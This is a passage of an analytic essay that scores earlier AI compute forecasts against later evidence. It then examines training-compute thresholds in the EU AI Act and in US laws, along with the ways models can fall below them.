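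Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, which Alexander considers impressive given how much companies have since spent on datacentres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%. The yearly growth factor was about 1.3 times what they assumed for physical compute and about 2.3 times for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error.

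Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown had retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

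Without that adjustment, effective compute would have grown about 4.7 times a year in her model, still less than half of Epoch AI's 10.7. Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task was easy by 2019.

The difference between the two rates matters much more than the arrival of reasoning models. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what Alexander has in mind, takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7. A one-time tenfold gain from reasoning shortens that by only one or two years. Epoch AI's rate also matches the one Ho and colleagues found for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so most of the error existed before OpenAI released o1.

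When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, held that a repair made after a failure counts in a theory's favour only if it yields new predictions that come true. Crox's date is a new prediction, but nobody can score it yet. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people now expect, but this is weak support because those people have seen the same data.

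Alexander also thinks that measurements of AI task length have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon estimate, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. This doesn't follow. Cotra's effective horizon can be much shorter than the task, so a model trained with short horizons might still do work that takes a person a week.

#### Yudkowsky's objection and others

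Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had objected that the whole method was unsound. He distrusted its comparisons with biology and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, in a way that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander counts only two breaks in the trends so far. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra's numbers already reflected, and task lengths began growing faster around 2024, when developers learned to use compute at test time. He doesn't think the second break was big enough to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

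Reasoning models partly fit the objection, because Cotra's formula had no term for thinking time. But the effect was about one order of magnitude, which her ranges were easily wide enough to cover. Another of Yudkowsky's arguments was more accurate. He reasoned that if deep learning would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would find something better first, so dates in the 2050s were too late either way. Deep learning now seems to be succeeding earlier than that.

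The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's model looked complicated but depended on one or two poorly researched numbers, and had mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for key growth rates where she should have used distributions, which made the model overconfident. Overconfidence is the most serious failing if the forecast was a best estimate. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

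### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered version of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this pattern implied 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. But OpenAI probably used less compute in the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than in the one for GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding.

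Epoch AI uses hypothetical dollar amounts to illustrate how reasoning methods can reduce training costs. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance by roughly a factor of ten, though that figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. A developer could then match GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

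This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. RL on a larger model takes more compute for every attempt and every experiment, and OpenAI would have needed more good training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

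GPT-5 therefore refutes any claim that a model this capable needed more training compute than GPT-4.5. It neither confirms nor refutes the claim that GPT-4.5's compute was enough, because GPT-4.5 hadn't been through the same RL. A best estimate of the compute needed, based on the GPT series, would have been too high, but the size of the error can't be calculated because OpenAI published neither model's training compute.

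The answer changes if one counts all of OpenAI's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and training budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5, the better model, therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, as a forecaster would expect.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, a model's rank by training compute was a poor guide to its rank by ability, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The largest run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 25 times GPT-4's total, but Grok 4 was not clearly better than OpenAI and Anthropic models trained with less compute.

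### Did progress still come from compute?

The opposite argument treats the same years as a success for the forecasts:

1. The forecasters expected AI to improve mainly because developers would use more and more compute.
2. Developers did, and AI improved.
3. Many sceptics had expected more compute to stop helping without new ideas.

Spending supports the factual part of the forecasts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times the rate in 2023, when it spent $433 million over the whole year. RL and long answers also use compute, so reasoning models don't count against the general idea behind them.

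But that idea is much weaker than a forecast. It supports expecting compute to matter, though it doesn't help anyone choose between 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP as the amount needed for full automation. Causation also runs both ways, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. And Anthropic's spending covers serving customers as well as training, so it could have grown this much even if training runs hadn't grown.

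Davidson and Aschenbrenner had both written about trading inference for training before o1 came out, so counting o1's long answers in their favour doesn't revise their forecasts after the fact. If a forecaster who had left out inference added it to the index in 2025, that would be a revision, and under Lakatos's test it would earn credit only by predicting something about later models.

#### Was pretraining only resting?

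Some people had concluded from GPT-4.5 that pretraining was finished as a way to improve models. GPT-4.5 scored lower on some tests than o3-mini, which cost about 50 times less to use, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this conclusion against Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so their algorithms should have been similar and most of the difference between them should come from pretraining compute. The essay fits a line to the eight models' benchmark scores and compute, then extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. According to the essay, people were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, which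 already had two years of post-training improvements.

The test isn't very strict, because it applies a trend from one company's models to another's and relies on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute. It does at least show that GPT-4.5's scores aren't evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

The essay predicts that developers will return to pretraining for economic reasons. RL teaches one domain at a time, so covering everything customers want would take RL in many domains. Long answers are expensive when millions of people use a model, and a larger model can reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued similarly that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

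Chips were the other constraint. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. He didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

#### The larger base models of 2026

It may have come sooner. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have taken as much. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's July 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

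The Mythos models brought a large jump in ability. *Reevaluating AI 2027* lists the length of tasks that models can complete, presumably at METR's stricter standard of 80% reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete 70-minute tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, could complete 186-minute tasks. That is 1.4 doublings in two months, compared with a recent trend of about one every four or five months.

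If Mythos Preview has a much larger base model than Opus 4.6, the jump suggests that more pretraining still helps, particularly when followed by RL. That fits the chess experiments, in which models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. Anthropic surely changed the data, the RL and the algorithms as well, so the jump is better evidence that more pretraining helps than it is for any estimate of how much.

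A shortage of text could make the next step harder. The same essay forecasts runs of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028, some 15 times more than Mythos 5. Better use of sparse models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, could double the benefit, making it equivalent to 30 times more compute. But by the essay's estimate, developers would then have only about a fifth of the text such a run needs, which might reduce the gain to the equivalent of 20 times more compute.

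### Compute nobody has spent yet

A third argument is that it's too early to score the forecasts at all:

1. A claim that Y FLOP will produce X can fail only after somebody has spent Y.
2. Nobody has spent anything near the amounts that Cotra and Davidson named.
3. Where a forecast depends on an amount that people now count in several ways, nobody can tell whether a developer has spent it.

The trouble starts with the second premise, because Cotra and Davidson stated their amounts in terms of 2020 algorithms. To compare a recent run with them, one has to multiply its FLOP by the gain in efficiency over the six years since. For a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the range of rates that Epoch AI considers plausible gives very different answers:

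| Yearly gain from algorithms | FLOP in 2020 terms | Amounts already passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 8 × 10^28 | Cotra's lifetime anchor (10^28) |
| 3× | 10^30 | The same |
| 10× | 10^33 | Also her short-horizon estimate (10^31) and Davidson's figure for automating 20% of tasks (10^32) |
| 50× | 2 × 10^37 | Also her medium-horizon estimate (3 × 10^34) and Davidson's figure for full automation (10^36) |

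Depending on the rate chosen, a judge can therefore say that developers have passed nearly all the thresholds or hardly any. Choosing the rate by looking at what models can do would be circular. The lifetime anchor is the only threshold passed in every row, yet the world economy isn't growing ten times as fast as before. That doesn't settle whether the forecast failed, because Cotra assumed that developers would have two to five years to learn to use that much compute.

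The premise about how to count training compute matters less often. The counts barely differ for DeepSeek-R1, so the choice between them would affect only a threshold very close to its total. The choice matters for models like Cursor's Composer 2.5 and for any developer that trains on a larger model's output.

Some parts of a forecast can be judged while others remain open. Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress was a claim about the years after 2020, and it was wrong regardless of what transformative AI turns out to need. It is fair to call the rest of the forecast unresolved, but a forecaster who says so every year, however large training runs become, is no longer making a prediction.

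Forecasting platforms face the same problem. Metaculus, where members of the public make forecasts, resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording leaves the answer unclear. In either case no forecaster gains or loses points. Annulment is fair to the people who answered, but if a platform annulled every question about training compute that reasoning models made unclear, the remaining record would come mostly from cases where the old way of counting still worked.

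People who grade their own forecasts can do much the same. In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team dropped its late-2025 compute predictions and some older benchmark predictions from its grading. It also declined to grade its prediction of China's largest compute budget because it had too little data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports these choices openly, but a reader who sees only the overall score won't know that it mostly leaves out compute.

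### Scoring the five forecasts

Some parts of each forecast have come due and others haven't.

| Forecast | What has come due | Result by December 2026 | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | Effective compute growing 3.6× a year | Too slow; about 10.7× | How much compute transformative AI needs |
| Davidson | The same growth rate; trading inference for training | Too slow; the trade happened | The 10^32 and 10^36 thresholds |
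| Direct Approach | Nothing | Not tested | Whether its upper limit is high enough |
| *Situational Awareness* | About one order of magnitude of effective compute a year | Roughly on pace | AI doing a researcher's job by 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | Compute, benchmarks and events up to mid-2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace | The superhuman coder in March 2027 |

Aschenbrenner's result depends on the guess about Mythos 5's training compute. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would use 65 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they added about 1.6 between March 2023 and mid-2026, for a total of about 3.4 orders of magnitude. He had expected 3 to 6 by the end of 2027.

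His prediction about AI researchers is harder to judge. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked it as open in mid-2026 because no AI had yet carried out research on its own from start to finish. OpenAI's agents have since proved the Navier–Stokes result with some help from staff. In November, however, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for employees.

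The 70–90% figure for *AI 2027* comes from its authors, and depends on which metrics they include and how they combine them. They think the early-2026 part of the story, about automated coding, was very close. They count the mid-2026 part as more of a miss, because China hasn't merged its AI projects as it does in the story. If progress continues at 75% of the predicted speed, AI able to replace a company's coders would arrive in mid-2027.

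The dropped compute predictions would have shown a mismatch. *AI 2027* described a public model trained with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025, about twice the largest run known from that year. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027* found its benchmark prediction nearly right. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September. So capability was close to schedule while compute was behind, though *AI 2027* hadn't said that one depended on the other.

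#### Cotra's video-game example

Cotra's most specific figure was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a small model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She gave it to illustrate her formula, not as a forecast, but it is worth checking because a benchmark now measures something similar.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in short puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The number of actions measures how much experience the player needed, so this result comes close to what Cotra described.

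By November other models were close behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%.

So developers have roughly reached X, and they have certainly spent Y, since GPT-4 alone took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That doesn't confirm Cotra's figure, because she meant compute spent entirely on learning to learn games, by a model with 3 billion parameters. The models that roughly reached X are very large general models that had first learned from most of the internet, and nobody has tried the run she described. The figure isn't refuted either, because a small specialised model might have reached X with 2 × 10^25 FLOP or much less.

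ARC's human testers also got through about nine games in 90 minutes, or ten minutes each, while Cotra had in mind games that take several hours to learn. With a horizon of ten minutes instead of an hour, her formula gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Longer games may still be a problem for AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it, but that was before GPT-6.

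### A version that can be scored

Cotra's example can become a proper forecast if it specifies everything that has caused trouble, including the inference set-up, which is the easiest part to underestimate. Under ARC's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. It scored 99.9% with a harness that lets the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from the harness that keeps hidden reasoning.

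A usable question would be: what is the smallest amount of training compute behind any model that scores at least 60% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2027? It would need these terms:

- Counting rule: all FLOP in the final run, including the base model's pretraining, whoever did it. Compute used to train a teacher model or generate synthetic data is recorded separately.
- RL share: forecasters give one estimate for the total and another for pretraining alone. If the developer publishes no split, only the total counts.
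- Inference budget: ARC's standard harness, with no training on ARC games, for at most $30,000 across the whole test. GPT-6 Astra's best run under that harness cost about $26,000.
- Algorithm date: physical FLOP, for any model released by the deadline, with no adjustment for efficiency.
- Benchmark: the semi-private test set as it stood in December 2026, even if ARC Prize later changes it.
- Resolver: ARC Prize for the score and Epoch AI for the compute. If no qualifying model has a usable compute estimate, the question resolves as "no qualifying model", and forecasters can give that outcome a probability too.

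*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets a similar condition in a prediction that AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI could have no special fine-tuning and only a generic scaffold, which rules out a system built for one game.

The resolver should also count only estimates based on hardware, or on parameters and tokens. That would exclude the figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, because it was estimated from benchmark scores.

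The estimated compute requirement depends most on which year's algorithms it assumes. Cotra's 2 × 10^25 FLOP assumed 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year for seven years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2,200, to roughly 10^22 FLOP. If training for games has benefited less than training for text, it could still be near 10^25. A forecaster has to settle on an estimate before the deadline, perhaps a median of 10^24 with an 80% range from 10^22 to 10^26. A qualifying model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would then fall within the range and show that 10^24 wasn't needed.

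## Compute thresholds in law and how to restate them

A legal compute threshold is also a prediction, though a much coarser one than Cotra's or Davidson's. Legislators who set one expect the models that need scrutiny to be trained with more than a stated amount of compute. They don't give a date or name a capability that has to appear at that amount. The prediction holds if most dangerous models fall above the threshold and most harmless ones fall below it.

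A threshold can therefore still be useful despite errors that would make a forecast wrong. Suppose reasoning training improved every model as much as ten times more pretraining would. A forecast that ignored this would be off by about a year, but the threshold would still pick out the most capable models, because their order wouldn't have changed. The threshold starts to fail when some models below it gain far more than the models above it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a sixth of GPT-4's total, but was far better at mathematics.

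### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The law then treats the model as a systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates a model's total training compute before the large pretraining run begins and notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The developer can use benchmark results or forecasts of them to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its own safety measures don't count. The Commission can also designate a model below the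 threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so the threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

The Commission uses a second, lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping documentation.

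#### What the Commission counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters
- generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer threw away
- training any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from

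Developers can leave out:

- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training reward models
- generating synthetic data that is public
- safety tests, and experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something

The Commission doesn't mention RL by name. RL updates the parameters, so the update step clearly counts. Generating the attempts, including failed ones, most likely counts as generating private synthetic data, because the model writes them for its own training. An RL run would then count at the full 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a reward model probably counts too, although training it doesn't.

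The rule on synthetic data can greatly change a model's compute total. Suppose a developer generates 100 attempts for each one used in training, so that generating the data takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it. If the training took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's total would be 1.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Epoch AI's rule would give 5 × 10^23. The Commission's rule would give the same figure if the developer published all the data.

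Everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run begins, even after release, counts as part of the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series are all built on GPT-4o, their training compute would count toward a single total. A separate compute threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model.

Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25 and would not have to notify anyone. This margin is small compared with Epoch AI's error bands for outside estimates, so regulators depend heavily on developers' own records.

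R1's training compute is about a third of the threshold on any reading of these rules. The Commission could still have designated R1, but its developer had no duty to notify.

#### Enforcement and a possible change

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these dates, according to the National Law Review.

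The Commission can change the 10^25 figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September.

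### American thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the total usually included pretraining and post-training compute, but not compute used to generate synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month, also used 10^26 FLOP as its threshold for "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped the framework a few months later.

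California kept the 10^26 figure in SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and covers models trained with more than that many operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law mentions RL but not synthetic data, whereas the Commission does the reverse.

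New York's RAISE Act started from the same figure but dealt with distillation directly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

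| Rule | Threshold | Counts RL? | Counts synthetic data? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, 2025 guidelines | 10^25 FLOP | Almost certainly, though not by name | Yes, unless public | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus a revenue test for the heaviest duties | Yes, by name | Not mentioned | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10^26 operations and $100 million; $5 million for distilled models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Signed later with changes |
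| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Yes, as post-training | No | Revoked in 2025 |

None of these totals includes the compute that users use to run a finished model. Ansari compares the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them addresses inference. As Ord points out, the EU's Code of Practice does require developers to consider inference compute when they assess a model's risks. But that duty begins only after a model has been classified as a systemic risk.

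### Lifting a model over the line

Ord argued in early 2025 that this omission could defeat thresholds altogether. Regulators use training compute to separate models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't. If inference compute also raises ability, a developer or user can make a model below the threshold perform like one above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27.

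Someone who wanted help with a few dangerous problems, such as making a biological weapon, could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on those alone, which would make many more models good enough for the purpose. Ord also suggested that OpenAI's deep research, a product built on o3, might already outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP.

By October 2025, Ord had softened the conclusion from "derail" to "complicate". Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the best models will probably still be above the threshold. With current methods, more inference also stops helping at some point, and getting past that point takes research.

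Ruiloba Portilla concluded in August 2026 that inference compute doesn't undermine the thresholds, because scores level off at high token counts and because, by his estimate, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

The exchange rate Ruiloba Portilla measured is consistent with Ord's example. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, using 10,000 times more inference makes up for about 2.9 orders of magnitude of training, close to Ord's three. The disagreement is therefore entirely about the flattening of gains from extra inference. Ruiloba Portilla's measured case covers a training gap of only one order of magnitude, so his data don't show that inference can make up for a gap as large as Ord imagined. But his data leave out repeated attempts, which replace the most training when answers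 are easy to check, as with software attacks, and Ord's worry seems most justified there.

How much gains from inference weaken a training compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU's law covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this level will rise over time. If every model gains from inference, the most advanced will still mostly be those with the most training compute. The gains are a bigger problem for a threshold meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because weaker models can reach that level later with more inference.

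MIRI's proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would require approval and oversight for any run above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla, whose project was part of a MIRI fellowship, advises allowing for the jump from inference when setting such limits.

### How developers can stay below a threshold

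Pistillo and Villalobos, cited by Ansari, list four ways to get an advanced model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can use extra inference, fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a small model into a larger one. Distillation has a similar effect.

The Commission's rule removes most of the advantage of reusing weights, because it counts the compute used to train them, but it does little about distillation. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A developer with a very large private model could release only student models distilled from it. Under the Commission's rule, each student's total would include the compute used to run the teacher but not the far larger amount used to train it.

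Developers can do all of this without intending to avoid the law. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they use more inference because it gives better answers. Meta distilled its two smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one for ordinary commercial reasons. An honest developer can therefore produce a model that falls below the threshold but that legislators would have wanted to cover, and an auditor checking its records would find nothing wrong.

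### How many models the thresholds cover

A fixed threshold can also fail by covering too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many released models would exceed each threshold. They started from total AI compute, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

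| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median by end of 2028 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models the EU would regulate could differ from the projections. Some developers won't release their models in Europe, and some large image and video models may not count as general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number. The underlying database lists only notable models, which probably makes the projected medians too low.

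The current number of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a figure of more than 30, while the company gave 12 "notable" models a month earlier, crediting Epoch AI both times. Kumar and Manning had already found about 30 in Epoch AI's data in April 2025, so neither figure can be a full count a year later. Steady percentage growth from 30 to their median forecast of 165 would put the number at about 60 by December 2026. Any published total is best read as a minimum because it can't include models whose developers publish nothing.

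Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models covered by 2028. Regulators could do this with very little effort, but R1's training compute would then be about a thirtieth of the threshold.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP based on the outside estimate for Mythos 5. A moving threshold would also release older models from scrutiny as the largest run grew, even though they were no less dangerous than before.

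### Counting more of the compute

The simplest fix is to count the compute used in every stage of training. This would cover models like Cursor's Composer 2.5, whose post-training probably used several times as much compute as its base model. It would not cover R1, whose total across all stages is still far below 10^25 FLOP. The EU's rule already counts nearly every stage, and its largest omission is the training of teacher models.

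Adding the teacher model's training compute in full would cover too much. Anyone who fine-tuned a small model on a frontier model's answers would inherit the frontier model's total, and a student project could end up with the duties of a large company. New York's original text avoided this with a $5 million minimum for distilled models. But distilling a model from 4 billion tokens of R1's reasoning would cost far less than that, so the minimum would also exempt the cheap distillation that spreads abilities fastest. The total would also be hard to check, because a developer that buys a rival's outputs seldom knows how much compute went into the rival's model, or even into generating the outputs.

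#### Weighting reinforcement learning

Because RL has lately added more ability per FLOP than pretraining, a regulator could multiply RL compute by some weight before adding it.

The weight is hard to choose. Epoch AI estimates that o1's gain on one benchmark was equivalent to nine times more pretraining, and that OpenAI got it by adding at most 10% to GPT-4o's compute. For the weighted total to be nine times larger, each FLOP of RL would have to count as at least 80 FLOP of pretraining. R1-Zero's RL run used only 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, so if it gave a similar gain, the weight for R1 would be between about 400 and 1,300. Much of the gain also comes from longer answers, which a weight on training can't separate out.

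A weight of 80 on RL compute would still leave R1 just under 10^25 FLOP. Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP. The same weight would multiply Grok 4's total by about 17, although Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than rivals trained with less compute. So the weight would have to fall as RL grows, and nobody has measured how fast. Regulators would also need to know how each developer splits compute between pretraining and RL, which most don't publish, and developers would have a reason to label RL as something else.

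### Separate limits for reasoning models

Ord suggested a lower tier instead. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus models above a smaller amount, perhaps 10^24, if their post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), but not gpt-oss-20b (about 5 × 10^23).

This makes the rule more complex, as Ord concedes, because a regulator has to decide which models have had the right kind of post-training. That was easier in early 2025, when only a few models reasoned at length. Now that reasoning training is common, the condition excludes fewer models each year, and the tier is becoming a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

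Lowering a threshold by a factor of ten should add perhaps 15 models a year, a rough estimate based on Kumar and Manning's data. In the years they studied, models in one size band took about ten times as much compute in total as models in the band ten times smaller, so each band held about the same number of notable models. The lower threshold should therefore add about as many models as there are in the band just above the old threshold. The true number is probably higher, since the database misses more of the smaller models.

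MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training covers RL more directly. It would have stopped Grok 4, whose post-training was about a thousand times larger. It would have allowed R1-Zero's RL run, while Nvidia's run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra would have been right at the limit.

The post-training limit is also high relative to MIRI's cap on training. A developer who pretrained with just under 10^24 FLOP could add about 10% more in post-training, the most that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for o1. The rules would therefore allow a gain like o1's, but the limit would prevent the much larger RL runs that followed.

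Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, as Microsoft did for Phi-4-reasoning, would not be caught either. An inspector would also have to tell pretraining from post-training, and the boundary can be unclear. For Cursor's models, for example, the developer took an open model and pretrained it further.

### Thresholds on inference

A law could also limit the inference compute anyone can use on one task. That would address Ord's argument directly, but he opposes it. Existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while this one would regulate what people do with them, which is harder to define and police.

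The compute used to generate tokens varies widely even among the most striking results. Assuming the compute per token of a compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, while Anthropic's project on a weakened AES cipher used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for a billion tokens. A limit just low enough to cover the Navier–Stokes work would be about 100 times too high to cover the AES work. Users could also avoid a limit by dividing a long task among several accounts.

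Cloud companies would be the natural place to check. They already know their largest training customers, who sign up for long jobs on thousands of chips. But inference arrives as small requests, many of them sent by software, and inspecting them raises privacy problems that inspecting a training run doesn't. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. Cloud companies also can't monitor people who download an open model and run it on private hardware.

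Inference limits seem more useful as a condition on companies that serve models than as a general threshold. The law could, for example, require a provider to look more closely at any customer whose use passes a certain amount.

### Thresholds on developers or spending

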